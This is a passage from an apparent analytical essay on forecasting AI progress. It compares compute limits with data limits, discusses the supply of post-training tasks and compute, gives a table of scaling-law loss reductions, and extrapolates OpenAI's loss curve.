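Tasks must also be the right difficulty. Many methods compare several attempts at one task, and the model learns only when the scores differ. With a pass/fail grader and groups of 16 attempts, the scores almost always differ on a task that the model solves half the time. They differ in only 1.6% of groups if the model solves the task once in 1,000 attempts, or fails it once in 1,000. A fixed set of tasks therefore loses value as the model improves, even if the model memorises nothing.

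DePue writes that hard tasks are already running short and that human experts now produce a large fraction of them. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, such as those that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. Epoch AI likewise wrote that the speed of building environments would probably limit this kind of training.

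Compute also limits post-training. Epoch AI reports that until late 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on later stages. New methods then made the later stages productive enough to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. By one estimate, compute for these stages is growing tenfold every four months. If pretraining compute stayed fixed, post-training compute would rise from a hundredth of it to an equal amount in eight months. The next tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that by more than nine. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that Grok 4 had almost reached parity, and that the acceleration from this catch-up may be a one-time gain that moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

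The capability record is compatible with a one-time gain. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in the comment series *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. The companies may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, which would explain both speedups. There could also be other causes, including AI help with research in Anthropic's case.

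A limit on pretraining text might matter less than one would infer from the loss curves. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that post-training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the shortage that matters for forecasts is of tasks and graders. To test for this shortage, a developer would train on a fixed set of tasks with increasing compute, then add new tasks while holding compute constant, and measure success on unseen tasks each time.

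### Forecasts under a compute limit and a data limit

Suppose a run has used 300 trillion effective tokens at the best ratio, and compute keeps growing. If text is still plentiful, model size and tokens grow together. If no more text exists, only the model can grow. The printed 2022 constants give these reductions in loss, in nats:

| Further growth in compute | Text plentiful | Text fixed | Compute with plentiful text that gives the same gain as in the fixed case |
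|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.020 | 0.016 | 6 times |
| 100 times | 0.034 | 0.024 | 18 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.043 | 0.027 | 31 times |
| Unlimited | 0.066 | 0.030 | 50 times |

The first tenfold increase in compute loses little of its value, the second is worth less than a threefold increase, and all further increases after the third are together worth less than a twofold increase. The limit of 50 is close to Epoch AI's estimate of up to two orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts compute growth in the largest runs at five times a year, so the first tenfold increase takes about 17 months. At that point, a forecast that extrapolated compute alone would be off by less than 0.004 nats, which is too little to notice, but the error would be much larger later.

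The value of a research advance also depends on which resource is limited. With plentiful text, a method that halves the compute needed for a given loss has the same effect as doubling the compute budget, and lowers the reducible loss by 10%. With fixed text and a very large model, the same saving lowers the loss by almost nothing, while a method that doubles the value of each token lowers the reducible loss by 18%. Forecasts for a compute-limited period should therefore track chips, budgets and training efficiency, while forecasts for a data-limited period should track the growth of usable text, the supply of generated text and tasks, and how quickly new methods increase what models learn from each token.

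Forecasts from OpenAI's loss curve depend heavily on which trend is extended. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, OpenAI would reach that range in April or May 2027 at its pace since February 2026, or between 2029 and 2030 at its earlier pace. If the recent pace came from unused compute and saved-up research, it should slow once OpenAI has used them up, even with ample text. A fixed stock of text won't necessarily slow it soon if it came from methods that can keep improving.

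A data limit could also change which companies lead. When compute is the limit, the developer with the most chips has the advantage, and models tend to be similar because they are trained on much the same internet text. DePue expects exclusive datasets to make models diverge, with each company strongest in the fields where it has bought or commissioned the best data. Epoch AI expects data scarcity to draw much more money into synthetic data, other kinds of data and data efficiency, and thinks these efforts will probably succeed. If they do, forecasts that assume today's methods would place the slowdown too early.
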